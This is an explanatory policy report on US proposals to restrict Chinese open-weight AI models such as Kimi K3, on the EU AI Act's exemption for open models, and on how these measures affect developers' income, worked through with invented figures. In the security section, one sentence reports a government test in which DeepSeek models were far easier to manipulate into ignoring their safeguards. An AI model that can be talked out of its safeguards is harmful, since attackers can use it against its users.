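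Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. Officials were considering security warnings, limits on government purchases and other pressure short of a ban, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarised an Axios report. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported a more serious threat, most obviously to Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Scott Bessent said the government could punish Chinese companies if it found that they had stolen American technology through distillation.

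American companies objected. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) reported in late July that 25 technology companies had signed an open letter arguing that American leadership in AI depended on building an ecosystem of open models. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state media outlet, reported in *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) that nearly 200 American start-ups had also asked the government not to cut off access to Chinese models.

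In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The threat against Moonshot remained, but the government had not carried it out. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from 20 November, reported that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Five days later, the Commerce Department added seven firms to the Entity List because they might divert advanced chips. Moonshot is not among the seven named in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

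Congress is considering narrower measures, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two of them. The table gives the latest known status of each proposal.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List or sanctions for Moonshot | Restrict American companies' dealings with Moonshot | Threatened in July, no action |
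| China FIREWALL Act | Ban the federal government from using or buying Chinese models, or software that relies on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October, not law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Ban the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, or models derived from them | Part of a bill, not law |
| Disclosure rule | Make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration |

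An Entity List entry might restrict what Moonshot can buy more than what it can sell to Americans. As Bot Mutiny's account of the November rule explains, the licence requirement covers goods, software and technology under American export rules, and it mainly limits what a listed company can obtain. ChinaTechNews.com describes the effect differently, saying a listing would effectively block American access to a company's technology without a licence. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and its revenue still grew fivefold in the first half of 2026. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, and a cautious cloud company might stop offering its models. Full Treasury sanctions would be much worse for Moonshot, because they generally forbid Americans to do business with the targeted company, including paying it royalties.

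### The arguments for and against restriction

The House committee compares Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, despite a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. The committee fears that companies will come to depend on Chinese models in the same way, and that models that were cheap to adopt could then become expensive. It cites the new licences that charge large users.

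The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that widespread use of Chinese AI would give China's ruling party leverage and spread its ideology, along with security flaws, into other countries' systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026).

The comparison with Huawei holds less well for dependence than for security. A carrier needs its supplier for parts and updates, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government or the developer does. It can also choose another model next time, although the committee says replacing one built into many products can take months. A royalty would make the model more expensive, but customers can switch if the price is too high.

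The evidence on security is mixed. Meinhardt and colleagues found no verified evidence that anyone had deliberately built a back door into an advanced AI system. They also report an American government test in which DeepSeek's models were 12 times as easy to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards as comparable American models. Running a model on trusted machines keeps the user's data out of China but does not correct faults in the model. Airbnb defended itself by telling Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, said that risks remain even on a company's own infrastructure.

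Opponents of restriction argue that it would harm American companies more than Chinese ones. The start-ups told the government that losing Chinese models would make them less competitive. Mark Zuckerberg said the United States had to rethink its policies for American firms to lead in open models, Reuters reported in August. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences against distillation could reduce the need for government action. The Chinese analysts quoted by People's Daily Online say the accusations are meant to protect American closed developers' high prices.

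Many opponents of a ban have money at stake, including Nvidia, Meta and the start-ups, while closed developers would gain customers from one. These interests don't make any of the arguments wrong, but the strongest evidence on either side is what companies did when they had a choice. Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor all used Chinese models although American ones were available, and Thomson Reuters retrained one of Alibaba's for its own products. Even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A ban would hurt such users, while criminals could keep the copies they already had.

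### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models offered in Europe, wherever their developers are based. Article 53 of its AI Act requires developers to write technical documentation for the authorities and to give information about their models to companies that build on them. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

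Article 53(2) exempts some open models from the two documentation duties. To qualify, a model's licence must let people obtain, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The copyright and training-data duties still apply.

Qiu and colleagues note that a model loses the exemption if its developer monetises it. This condition comes from recital 103, in the Act's explanatory introduction, which excludes anything "provided against a price or otherwise monetised", including through technical support, other services or a software platform. The exclusion also applies if the developer collects users' personal data in return, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Putting a model on a public download site does not in itself count as monetisation.

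Read literally, the recital would rule out nearly every way of earning directly from an open model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are more lenient. They allow a developer to offer optional paid services as long as people can still get and use the model for free. So a company that publishes its weights and also runs a paid API can probably keep the exemption. But it would lose the exemption if it required users above a certain size to pay or get a separate commercial licence, as Kimi K3's licence does for large hosts.

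The rule therefore puts extra paperwork on developers that rely on royalties, but not on those that can fund a model without charging for it. Nvidia can give Nemotron away and sell chips, and a foundation can pay for a model out of donations.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the two documentation duties cost a developer $500,000 a year. A company that expects $210 million in royalties will readily pay this. One that expects $300,000 would do better to publish its model under a free licence. The rule is therefore more likely to discourage small developers than large ones from charging.

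The exemption hardly matters for developers at the frontier because it does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimates above, Apertus and Kimi K2.5 are below this threshold, but GPT-5 is at more than six times the threshold. The developer of an open model trained at that scale would face the full set of duties even if the model earned no money.

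### What each measure does to a developer's income

The invented open developer from earlier can show how much these measures might matter. It charged its hosts a 30 per cent royalty and lost $40 million, and outside hosts made $700 million of the sales. Suppose that American hosts make half of those sales, or $350 million, and pay the developer $105 million in royalties.

| Measure and assumed effect | Developer's result |
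|---|---|
| No change | $40m loss |
| Disclosure rule: American hosts lose 10 per cent of their sales of the model | $51m loss |
| Government purchasing ban: American hosts lose 20 per cent | $61m loss |
| Sanctions: American hosts stop selling the model | $145m loss |
| State support: a government pays $100 million of the developer's computing costs | $60m profit |

Under a permissive licence, the developer would have no royalties to lose to sanctions, but it would already be losing $250 million a year. Restrictions on hosting therefore do the most harm to open developers that have found a way to charge.

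Customers would move much of the $350 million to other models. Some of it could help American open developers such as Meta, Amazon and Reflection AI. Reflection, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. The House committee found that the United States lacked an open model that could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. Where no American open model was good enough, the money would go to closed developers.

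The proposed purchasing rules could also hurt American open developers. Section 1651 covers models made by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling a restricted one. Most of the large American open models released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, so the Defense Department would be unable to buy many of them. Cursor's Composer 2, which is based on Kimi, would probably be excluded too. Developers that trained models from scratch would gain a protected market, though only for government work.

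Public grants raise an open laboratory's income without taking customers from anyone, at least until its free models are good enough to replace paid ones. A government contract to install or adapt an open model is closer to ordinary revenue. The developer can win it while keeping the weights open, but other contractors can bid too.
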